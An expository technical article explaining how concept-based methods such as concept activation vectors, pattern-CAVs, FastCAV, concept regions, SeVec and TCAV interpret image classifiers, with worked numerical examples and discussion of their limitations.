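# Explaining image classifiers with concept vectors and semantic probability diagrams

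## What a concept-based explanation claims

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra", "fire engine" or "melanoma". Most classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes on labelled pictures. No programmer writes the rule that separates zebras from horses, and looking at the weights doesn't reveal it. Concept-based explanations are methods for describing that rule in ordinary visual terms, such as stripes, beaks, wrinkles or the colour red. A typical result is a sentence like "stripes matter to this classifier's zebra class", usually with a number attached.

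That sentence can mean several things, and different methods give evidence for different meanings. Telling these meanings apart requires some familiarity with the arithmetic.

### From pixels to a class score

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on 1.28 million pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. A photograph of a zebra enters the network as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all.

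The first layer slides 64 filters, each a 7 × 7 window of weights, across this grid. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the window by the weights, adds the products, rescales the sum and replaces negative results with zero. The result is called an activation. One filter's activations at all positions form a map called a channel, with high values where the picture matches the filter's pattern. The windows move two pixels at a time, so this layer produces 64 channels of 112 × 112 activations. This sliding operation is called convolution, which gives convolutional networks their name.

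Later layers do the same to the channels below them instead of to the pixels. In ResNet-50 the grid shrinks in four stages, to 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and finally 7 × 7, while the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048. A unit near the end draws on a large part of the photograph and may respond to something like a hoof or a striped flank, though training doesn't require it to respond to anything a person could name.

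The next step is global average pooling, which *Network In Network* (2013) introduced as a replacement for a bulkier final stage. It reduces each of the 2,048 channels to its average over the 49 positions, which discards the information about where a pattern occurred. The zebra photograph is now a vector of 2,048 numbers. The last layer turns this vector into 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

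pₖ = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Here x is the image, fₖ(x) is the logit for class k, and pₖ is the softmax probability for that class.

It helps to split the network in two at a chosen layer. Let g(x) be the vector of activations at that layer and h the rest of the network up to the logits, so that f(x) = h(g(x)). If the split comes right after the pooling step, g(x) has 2,048 entries and h is just the final weighted sums. If it comes at the 14 × 14 stage, g(x) has about 200,000 entries and h also includes several layers of filtering. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) splits the network the same way but calls the first part f and the second g.

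### Why the softmax figure gives no reasons

A network that responds to stripes and one that responds to dry yellow grass could both assign the same photograph a softmax probability of 0.98 for "zebra". High accuracy on a test set wouldn't distinguish them either if most of the zebras in the test set also stand in dry grass.

A classifier can perform better than chance by relying on something other than the condition it was trained to detect. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans. It reached 60.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but their analysis of its activations suggested that it was using the person's sex rather than alcohol's effects on the brain. When they retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy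 fell to 53.3 per cent.

The softmax probability of a class can also rise because the logits of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed this out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and therefore worked with the logit, as has much of the later literature.

With the cut after pooling, the logit does come apart exactly:

fₖ(x) = bₖ + Σᵢ wₖᵢ gᵢ(x)

The term wₖᵢ gᵢ(x) is unit i's contribution to class k, and bₖ is the constant. *VisionLogic* (2025), a method for explaining trained classifiers, adds these contributions from largest to smallest until the original prediction reappears. The resulting short list of units is enough to produce the prediction. The list is a complete arithmetic account, but it doesn't explain the prediction to a person, because nobody yet knows what unit 1,204, for example, responds to.

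### What a saliency map shows

A saliency map is an image in which brighter pixels mark more important parts of the input. Simonyan and colleagues measured each pixel's importance by how fast the class logit changes as that pixel changes, taking the largest absolute value over the three colours. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, arrived at a map by another route. They took the last set of channels before pooling and, at each position (r, s), added them up with the weights of the class in question:

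Mₖ(r, s) = Σᵢ wₖᵢ aᵢ(r, s)

Here aᵢ(r, s) is the activation of channel i at that position. Averaging this map over all positions gives the logit, apart from the constant, so the map fully distributes the class score over the image. But because the formula sums over channels, the map doesn't show which channels produced the score at each position. A position that scores 6 because of a stripe-like channel looks identical to one that scores 6 because of a grass-like channel.

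So the map answers "where" and leaves "what" to the viewer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give a good example with a network that estimates age from faces. For three people, whom the network placed in the groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, the maps all highlighted the region around the eyes. Their own method separates the contributions channel by channel and then shows sample pictures for each channel. It linked the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, the middle one to more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows, and the oldest to wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs. In another case, a woodpecker called the Northern Flicker, the map pointed to the head, with its black eye and red stripe. It couldn't show whether colour or shape was decisive there, and the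 channel analysis ranked the dotted texture of the plumage above either. (The names for the channels came from the researchers looking at sample pictures, so they are interpretations too.)

The other limitation is that each map covers only one picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, imagine two photographs of cats in which the ears are brighter on one map than on the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", someone would have to inspect hundreds of maps and form an impression. People are also poor at drawing conclusions from such maps. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe an experiment in which people were barely better than chance at telling which of two cues a classifier relied on.

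### Concepts and concept vectors

Concept-based methods start from what an image shows, but researchers don't fully agree on what a concept is. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) reviews several definitions and adopts a broad one, in which a concept is a notion that natural language can describe. This includes a property of the whole scene ("sunny"), an object or a part of one ("beak"), a material, a texture or a colour. Another definition it quotes also requires the feature to be important for the model's decision. That requirement seems unwise, because it assumes by definition what the explanation is supposed to find out. In what follows, a concept is a property of an image that a person can name, whether or not any classifier responds to it.

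Researchers define a concept with example pictures. To define "striped", Kim and colleagues collect photographs of striped things, and for some of their concepts 30 images from a search engine were enough. The pictures don't have to come from the classifier's training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its classes.

A concept vector links a concept to the network. The activations g(x) are a list of m numbers, so each image is a point in m-dimensional space. A concept vector v is any direction in that space that someone takes to stand for a concept, and the product v · g(x) measures how strongly the concept registers for the image. The simplest v picks out a single unit, but networks tend to spread information over many units, so most methods weight many of them.

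The idea that concepts correspond to directions is an assumption, usually called the linear representation hypothesis. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) relies on it under that name. If a network encodes a concept in a more complex way, a method that looks for directions will underrate the concept or miss it.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers why the classifier labeled one particular photograph "zebra", while a global explanation covers why it gives photographs that label in general. The two can differ and both be correct. For example, stripes may matter a lot across the class but not at all in a photograph where mist hides them. Researchers use these terms differently. Wan and colleagues call class-level explanations "semi-local" and reserve "global" for accounts of the model that don't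 depend on a category. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) applies "global" to the mapping from concepts to internal features, which stays the same from image to image.

### Present, encoded, used

"Stripes matter to the zebra class" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Is the concept present in the image? A person can answer this by looking at the photograph, and the network doesn't come into it.

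A network encodes a concept such as stripes if the activations g(x) alone are enough to tell whether the image contains stripes. The usual test is a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict "striped" or "not striped" from g(x). If the probe does well on new images, the activations at that layer contain the information.

Whether the classifier uses the concept for this class is a question about h. The classifier uses stripes for "zebra" if changing only the stripes would change its output for "zebra".

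A network can encode stripes without using them, so answering the second question does not settle the third. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested networks on artificial images that varied in shape, texture and colour. Their probes recovered colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights. After a network was trained on one of the three properties, probes recovered the other two less accurately from its upper layers, but still better than chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such information may be "leftover" from earlier processing and never used by later steps.

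Suppose a network has two units, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to an upright mane, and a zebra photograph produces g(x) = (5, 4). The zebra logit gives the stripe unit weight 0 and the mane unit weight 2, so it equals 8. The horse logit is fixed at 3, which makes the softmax probability for "zebra" 0.993. If the animal were plain brown, the stripe unit would drop to 0, but the zebra logit would still be 8 and the probability still 0.993. The network encoded the stripes, but the classifier did not use them. Across a collection of zebra and horse photographs, however, the stripe unit would correlate almost perfectly with the zebra probability, because animals with upright manes tend to be the ones with stripes. This is an example of confounding. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a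 bird, where "has red plumage" may be active on every picture of a cardinal while the crest drives the prediction.

Rane and colleagues tested a real version of the example by training a skin-cancer classifier on photographs of skin lesions. They then pasted the circular rim of a microscope lens into test photographs, mostly those of melanomas. The rim didn't appear in the training photographs, so the classifier couldn't have learned it as a sign of cancer, but the early layers still encoded it. As the researchers made the rim and melanoma coincide more closely in the test photographs, a linear probe gave the rim a growing share of the total importance, up to 12 per cent, although the classifier hadn't changed. The rim's absence from training doesn't strictly prove that it had no effect on the output, since an unfamiliar pattern can still change a logit. The better evidence is that the rim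 accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the last two layers, after adjusting for the diagnosis and the other concepts.

A network can also use information that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count simple shapes. This kind of network cuts the image into patches and keeps a separate vector for each patch, along with one summary vector. To test for use, they copied a vector from the run on one image into the run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the shapes' patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet copying those patches' vectors changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying a patch's vector could change an answer of 1 to 2. This is one small network on artificial images, and the last-layer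 result arises partly because the count has already passed into the summary vector by then. The middle-layer result is more worrying for anyone who screens concepts with probes, because it means a weak probe result doesn't rule out use.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend the obvious remedy of selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. The investigator must still choose which output to measure. Suppose the horse logit in the two-unit network is 8 minus the stripe activation. With stripes it is 3, as before, and the zebra probability is 0.993. Repainting the animal to remove its stripes raises the horse logit to 8 and lowers the zebra probability to 0.5, but leaves the zebra logit unchanged.

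## Computing a concept vector from example images

The usual way to compute a concept vector is to collect images that show the concept and images that don't, train a linear probe to tell their activations apart, and take the direction from the probe's weights. Kim and colleagues introduced this method and called the result a concept activation vector (CAV). Later methods also start from example images but compute the vector differently. The choice of method matters because two vectors computed from the same images can give opposite results about whether a concept raises or lowers a class's logit.

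### The standard recipe

For "striped", the analyst pairs photographs of striped things with a negative set of random photographs, runs the network on both sets and records the activations g(x) at one layer. Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer, so a 14 × 14 grid with 1,024 channels becomes a vector of 200,704 numbers. Flattening treats the same channel at two positions as two unrelated units, so stripes in a corner count as different evidence from stripes in the middle. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) instead averages each channel over the grid, which leaves 1,024 numbers and reduces the computation.

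The probe gives each picture the score w · g(x) + b. The labels are t = 1 for concept pictures and t = −1 for the others. The most common probe is a linear support vector machine (SVM), whose training looks for the w and b that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − tᵢ (w · g(xᵢ) + b)) + λ‖w‖²

A picture adds nothing to the first term if its score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Otherwise, the further its score falls short, the more it adds. The second term keeps the weights small, and λ sets how strongly it does so. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) lists logistic and ridge regression as other common choices.

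The points with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The weight vector w is perpendicular (or "normal") to this boundary, and the CAV is w scaled to length 1. A step along the CAV raises the probe's score more than any other step of the same length.

The negative set determines what the vector means. If the negatives are random photographs, the vector captures whatever distinguishes the striped pictures from pictures in general. Kim and colleagues also compute relative CAVs, using dotted and meshed textures as negatives for "striped", so that the vector reflects stripes as opposed to other patterns. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend taking the positive and negative images from a single class when the concept is a suspected spurious cue. If most horse photographs carried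 a watermark and few others did, comparing watermarked with clean pictures across all classes would produce a vector that mixes "watermark" with "horse".

### Detecting a concept versus producing it

Training finds the weights that best separate the two sets. The resulting direction can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations, even in a layer with only two units.

Suppose that stripes raise unit 1 by 1 on average and leave unit 2 alone. The difference between the average activations with and without stripes is then d = (1, 0). Both units also respond to the picture's contrast, which varies whether or not there are stripes. This makes them rise and fall together, with a noise covariance of

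Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

If the noise is normally distributed, the best linear probe has the direction Σ⁻¹d, known as Fisher's linear discriminant. Here Σ⁻¹ is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so the probe's direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from d.

Unit 2 carries information about contrast but none about stripes. Contrast is the noise in unit 1, so the probe's negative weight on unit 2 cancels much of that noise. Along d, the two sets' averages are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so a threshold halfway between the averages classifies 69 per cent of pictures correctly. Along (1, −0.8), the averages are still 1 apart, but the variance is 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.64 = 0.36. The standard deviation falls to 0.6 and accuracy rises to 80 per cent.

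Now suppose the gradient of the zebra logit at this layer is (0.5, 0.7), meaning that the logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation in unit 1 and by 0.7 for each in unit 2. The logit's sensitivity to a concept vector is the product of the gradient and the vector:

- mean difference: (0.5, 0.7) · (1, 0) = 0.5
- probe's direction: (0.5, 0.7) · (1, −0.8) = −0.06

One vector implies that stripes favour "zebra", and the other, (1, −0.8), implies that they count against it. The first implication is correct, because adding stripes to a picture moves the activations by (1, 0) on average. A step along (1, −0.8) also removes contrast, which lowers the logit slightly more than the added stripes raise it. The TCAV score counts only signs, so the small size of this decrease makes no difference to the score.

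*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls the two kinds of vector encoding and decoding directions. It models an activation vector as αs + βu, where s is the encoding direction, α is the strength of the concept, and u is a "distractor" whose strength β is unrelated to the concept. The decoding direction is the set of weights that recovers α from the activation vector.

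### Difference of means, pattern-CAVs and FastCAV

To estimate the encoding direction, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turn the regression around. A probe predicts the label from all the activations together. Their pattern-CAV predicts each activation from the label:

v = cov(g(x), t) / var(t)

Each unit gets its own regression, so its entry in the concept vector doesn't depend on the noise in other units. With yes-or-no labels, the formula reduces to the average activation vector of the pictures with the concept minus the average of those without it, up to a constant factor. In the two-unit example, the formula gives (1, 0).

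The two kinds of vector also respond differently to the scale of the activations. If unit 1's activations become 1,000 times larger, the pattern-CAV's first entry grows by the same factor. The first weight of a logistic probe trained without a penalty on large weights shrinks by a factor of 1,000, because the smaller weight now makes the same contribution to the output. Rescaling the activations before training reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people computing CAVs commonly skip this step.

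They tested the pattern-CAV and the SVM's vector on pictures to which they could add a concept. They put a timestamp on 1 per cent of the melanoma photographs in a skin-lesion collection, brightened 20 per cent of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated artificial birds with exchangeable parts. They took the difference between each picture's activations with and without the concept as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and on all three collections, the pattern-CAV pointed closer to this direction than the SVM's vector did, while the SVM separated the pictures better. The pattern-CAV's closer match is partly built into the test, because averaging those paired differences gives exactly a difference of means. It still confirms that the SVM's direction departs from the actual change in real networks and not only in two-unit examples.

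Pahde and colleagues also built a two-dimensional classifier whose gradient was perpendicular to the concept's direction, so the concept couldn't affect the output. When they rotated the distractor, the sensitivity computed with the pattern-CAV stayed at zero, while the sensitivity computed with the SVM's vector changed with the distractor's angle.

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, arrived at nearly the same formula while trying to save time. They subtract the average of all the pictures, m, from the activations of the concept pictures P, and average the result:

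v ∝ (1/|P|) Σ (g(x) − m), summed over x in P

Since m lies on the line between the means of the two sets, the vector from m to the concept mean is parallel to the difference of means, whatever the sizes of the sets. FastCAV and the pattern-CAV therefore have the same direction for yes-or-no labels, although the FastCAV paper presents its method as a quick substitute for the SVM and the pattern-CAV paper presents its method as a correction to the SVM.

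FastCAV was on average 46.4 times as fast as the SVM, and up to 63.6 times. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, which has 100,352 activations, it computed one vector in 0.3 seconds instead of 13.8. Kim and colleagues typically train 500 vectors per concept to check that a result isn't due to the particular random photographs used. At these speeds, that would take about two hours with the SVM and two and a half minutes with FastCAV. For the largest network in the comparison, the SVM runs over all layers hadn't finished after four days.

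Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 concept pictures, the minimum they recommend, and 60 random ones for each vector. Accuracy on new pictures was about the same for both methods, at 98 per cent each in that last ResNet-50 layer. This seems to conflict with the SVM's better separation in the experiments of Pahde and colleagues, and with the 80 against 69 per cent in the two-unit example. A likely explanation is that cancelling noise requires knowing how the units vary together, and 120 pictures are too few to estimate this well for 100,000 units. The full Fisher discriminant, which relies on such an estimate, averaged only 72 per cent across ResNet-50's layers, against 89 per cent for FastCAV.

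In the last layer of ResNet-50, the cosine similarity between the FastCAV and SVM vectors averaged 0.78. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of its support vectors, the pictures on or inside its margin. At that layer these made up 77 per cent of the concept pictures and 98 per cent of the random ones, so the sum is fairly close to a difference of two averages. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat such similarities as high, and they are high for 100,352 dimensions, where two random directions would have a similarity near zero. But a cosine of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees, the same angle as in the two-unit example, where the sign flipped. When the researchers repeated some of Kim and colleagues' analyses with both vectors, the importance of the concepts came out much the same, so such flips are not necessarily common enough to change a conclusion about a whole class.

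The difference of means is the better vector for measuring how a concept affects a logit, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* uses this vector, the pattern-CAV, as its default. However, the distractor must be independent of the concept, and the formula can't correct for any dependence between them. If the striped pictures also contain more grass than the random ones, the vector will represent grass as well as stripes. Pahde and colleagues still suggest the probe for deciding whether a picture shows a concept.

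### Regions in place of vectors

All of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object that nothing in a network's training requires this. For example, a network's final layer can separate tigers, lions, zebras and cows without putting the striped animals, tigers and zebras, on the same side of a linear boundary.

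For example, suppose one unit is 1 for cats and −1 for hoofed animals, and another is 1 for savannah and −1 for anywhere else. Lions are then at (1, 1), tigers at (1, −1), zebras at (−1, 1) and cows at (−1, −1). Each class has its own corner, so weighted sums can pick it out. But the striped animals, tigers and zebras, are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from lions and cows. The striped and plain animals both average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero.

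Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They measure the closeness of two activation vectors with a kernel κ, a function that gives higher values to nearer points, and define the concept density at a point h as

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, g(x⁺)) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, g(x⁻))

Here x⁺ runs over the N pictures with the concept and x⁻ over the N without it. The density is positive where concept pictures are the closer neighbours. In practice, an SVM with the same kernel defines the region's border. The border can curve around separate clusters, and the SVM doesn't have to use every picture in each evaluation.

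The regions classified new examples more accurately than CAVs on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and 112 visual attributes of birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The difference was largest in the deepest layers, which have fewer units, making it harder to separate positive from negative examples with a flat boundary.

A flexible probe can assemble a concept that the network never formed, so higher accuracy doesn't make the region a better account of what the network encodes. In the four-animal example, a region would identify striped animals perfectly although neither unit responds to stripes, because "cat outside the savannah, or hoofed animal on it" describes the same animals. Regions also have no single direction along which to measure a logit's sensitivity. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead use the share of a class's pictures that fall inside the region,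 which measures how often the concept appears to be present but not whether the class score depends on it.

### SeVec

Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, compute a vector without negative examples. Citing earlier findings that the pattern of active units carries most of the meaning, they discard the sizes of the activations. For each concept picture xᵢ they

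1. write 1 for every unit with a positive activation and 0 for the rest, which gives a vector aᵢ;
2. divide aᵢ by its length, so that each picture counts equally;
3. add up the results to get A = Σᵢ aᵢ/‖aᵢ‖;
4. divide A by its own length.

The result is the concept's semantic vector, or SeVec. Of all vectors of length 1, it has the highest total cosine similarity to the binarised pictures. For any vector v of length 1, that total equals A · v, which is largest when v points the same way as A.

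For example, two pictures might produce activations (3, 0, 0.2, 0) and (6, 0, 0, 0) in a four-unit layer. Setting each positive activation to 1 gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), and scaling these to unit length gives (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). Their sum is (1.71, 0, 0.71, 0), which scales to the SeVec (0.92, 0, 0.38, 0). The larger entry belongs to the unit that was active on both pictures. In the first picture, the 0.2 counted as much as the 3, whereas a difference of means would have nearly ignored it.

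A SeVec thus records roughly how often each unit is active when the concept is present. Because there is no negative set, units that are active on almost every photograph get high weights for every concept. A difference of means would largely cancel those weights.

Gu and Tresp tested their vectors at the first fully connected layer of VGG16 by retrieving the most similar pictures from ImageNet's validation set. The retrieved pictures showed the right concept for textures and materials, but not for colours. They concluded that colour isn't essential to such deep layers. They added that VGG16 lost little accuracy on grey versions of the photographs and regained all of it after retraining.

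The grey photographs show that the network can work without colour, but the layer may still encode it. Kim and colleagues found that linear probes detected colours with high accuracy throughout the networks they examined. Those were different networks, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other. But the SeVecs for colours could also have failed because the method discards the sizes of activations and uses no negative set.

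### Checking a vector

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a vector. With 200,000 activations and 100 pictures, a probe can separate almost any two sets perfectly during training, so high training accuracy doesn't show that the vector represents a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on a held-out set one third the size of the training set. Colours scored well at every layer, whereas objects and people scored better towards the end of the network. Schmalwasser and colleagues followed texture concepts through the training of a ResNet-50 and ranked them by how early and how well a vector could detect them. "Wave" ranked first in the initial block of the network's four and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. An analyst who tries only one layer may wrongly conclude that the network lacks a concept.

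A more informal check is to take pictures that weren't used to compute the vector and sort them by the cosine similarity between v and g(x). When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs of CEOs showed suits and ties. The vector reflected how the examples looked, which may not be what the analyst meant by "CEO".

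An analyst can also synthesise a picture by repeatedly adjusting random pixels to increase v · g(x). Kim and colleagues did this for a knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and judged that the results resembled the concepts. Pahde and colleagues took the units with the largest weights in their timestamp vectors and found pictures that strongly involved each one. The main units in the pattern-CAV responded mainly to the timestamp, while several of those in the SVM vector responded to other things.

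Held-out accuracy measures how well a vector detects a concept, so using it to select a vector gives the wrong one when the purpose is to measure a class's sensitivity to the concept. In the two-unit example, (1, −0.8) would be selected because its accuracy is 80 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the direction in which stripes move the activations. Testing that direction directly requires pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, which nobody has for most everyday concepts.

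### Single units or directions

Researchers moved from single units to weighted combinations partly because many units seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a unit in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Gu and Tresp found that changing activations to match a SeVec raised the probability of the corresponding class, while boosting its single most relevant unit did almost nothing.

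That view is now disputed. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a unit's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. This estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, a language model, and doesn't by itself show that the same is true of image classifiers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also studied language models and found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) responds that larger language models need more units at each step to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

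Cammarata also reports that in the original Inception v1, an image classifier, almost no units in the last layer were easy to interpret, but after changes to the architecture 99 to 100 per cent of them were. Whether units are easy to interpret may therefore depend on the network's design. Concept vectors would still be needed even if every unit were interpretable, because an analyst's concept might not match any single unit. For example, if separate units respond to zebra flanks, tiger flanks and striped shirts, then "striped" is a weighted combination of all three.

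## Scoring a class's sensitivity to a concept

A CAV is computed for a layer and a concept, without reference to any class. Kim and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to relate it to a class. For each image of the class, TCAV measures how fast the class's logit would change if the image's activations moved along the CAV. It then counts the images for which the logit would rise.

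### From one image to a class

For an image x and a class k, the sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = lim [hₖ(g(x) + εv) − hₖ(g(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(g(x)) · v, as ε goes to 0

Here v is the CAV and ∇hₖ(g(x)) is the gradient of the class logit, so S(x) is the product already used to compare concept vectors. A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative, but TCAV stops the backward pass at the chosen layer and combines the rates for all its activations into one number for the concept. The class score is a proportion:

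TCAV score = (images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all images of class k)

Suppose a layer has two units, the CAV for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6), and the class consists of four zebra photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | S(x) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.52 | yes |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.18 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.3) | 0.02 | yes |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.5) | −0.22 | no |

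The score is 3/4, or 0.75. Photograph 3 counts as much as photograph 1, although its sensitivity is 26 times smaller. The photographs don't have to show stripes, because S(x) describes how a little more of the concept would change the logit, rather than the effect of stripes already in the picture.

The gradient differs between images because later layers replace negative sums with zero, so different units pass on their signal for each image. No such layer remains after ResNet-50's pooling step, so if the network is split there, the gradient is the same list of weights for every image. S(x) is then also constant, and any single CAV gives a score of exactly 0 or 1.

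### The significance test and relative CAVs

A high score can arise by chance from the random pictures used to train the CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore compute a score with each of the 500 or so CAVs they train for a concept, and run a two-sided t-test of the hypothesis that the mean score is 0.5. The test is two-sided because a concept can also consistently lower the logit, which gives a score near 0. They also halve the significance threshold (a Bonferroni correction with m = 2) to reduce false discoveries.

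With 500 runs, the test detects very small differences from 0.5. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then t = 0.03 / (0.2/√500) ≈ 3.4, which is easily significant at the 0.025 level. A significant result therefore means that the score reliably differs from 0.5, but the concept may still matter little. The test does remove some bad results. In one layer of GoogLeNet (Inception v1), it rejected "dotted", which had a high score for zebras.

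Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) note in *Best of both worlds* that the published code compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures, not with a fixed 0.5 as in the published description. The example call on Kim and colleagues' code page specifies only two random runs, which is fine for a demonstration but gives anyone who copies it almost no statistical test.

Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to have similar CAVs, so their separate scores don't distinguish them well. For such cases Kim and colleagues use the relative CAVs described earlier, with pictures of the other concept as the negative set. A score of 1.0 for stripes relative to dots then means that trading dots for stripes raises the logit, which would also happen if stripes were irrelevant and dots counted against the class. With two concepts, swapping them reverses the vector,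 so their scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero.

### What Kim and colleagues found

Many of the results for GoogLeNet and a later network, Inception V3, were unsurprising. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" was the most important of the concepts tested, which was consistent with an earlier synthetic picture of a dumbbell that included an arm holding it.

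The results on gender and race attracted more concern. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", a correlation that other researchers had already noticed. The training data had no labels for gender or race, so the networks must have learned these associations from the photographs. The race concept's signal grew stronger in layers closer to the output, whereas textures such as stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. The scores measure sensitivity to whatever a concept's example pictures had in common, so a confounding feature could have produced them.

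To test the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They trained four networks at different noise levels. At 30 per cent noise, for example, each caption had a 30 per cent chance of being replaced by a random word, so a cab might be captioned "rabbit". They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the object, and if it fell, the network had relied on the caption.

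For cabs, the networks used the object at every noise level, and the object's TCAV score was high throughout. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the object's score both rose with the noise. This is decent evidence that the score can track reliance on a concept, but it comes from comparing curves for four small experiments with only an approximate ground truth.

Kim and colleagues then showed saliency maps for two of these networks, with 0 and 100 per cent noise, to 50 people recruited online. Each person did six tasks, covering three classes and two kinds of map. In each task they looked at four pictures with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were on ten-point scales. They identified the more important concept only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People who answered wrongly were about as confident as those who answered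 correctly.

That result counts against saliency maps, but it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because nobody in the experiment saw TCAV scores. Schrouff and colleagues later tested this more directly, using a modified class-level score that takes sizes into account. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants with no explanation were right 69 per cent of the time, those with class-level concept scores 65 per cent, and those who also received concept scores for each picture 82 per cent. This suggests that a class-level score is a poor guide to a particular prediction, but it wasn't a fair test of class-level explanations, because the task concerned individual pictures, many of them deliberately odd.

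In the medical example, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 using photographs of the retina. At level 4, concepts that doctors use for the diagnosis scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At level 1, a type of aneurysm typical of level 2 also scored fairly high. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and the doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would want the network to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

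However, the score doesn't quite explain those errors. A positive sensitivity at level 1 means more aneurysms would raise the level 1 logit, which by itself would make a level 2 grade less likely. To explain the overgrading, one would have to show that aneurysms raise the level 2 logit more than the level 1 logit.

### What the score discards

TCAV keeps only the sign of S(x), so a concept that raises the logit by a negligible amount in every image scores 1.0, the same as a concept that decides the classification. A concept with no consistent effect should score about 0.5, but a reader who sees "0.5" next to "stripes" may well mistake it for a moderate effect.

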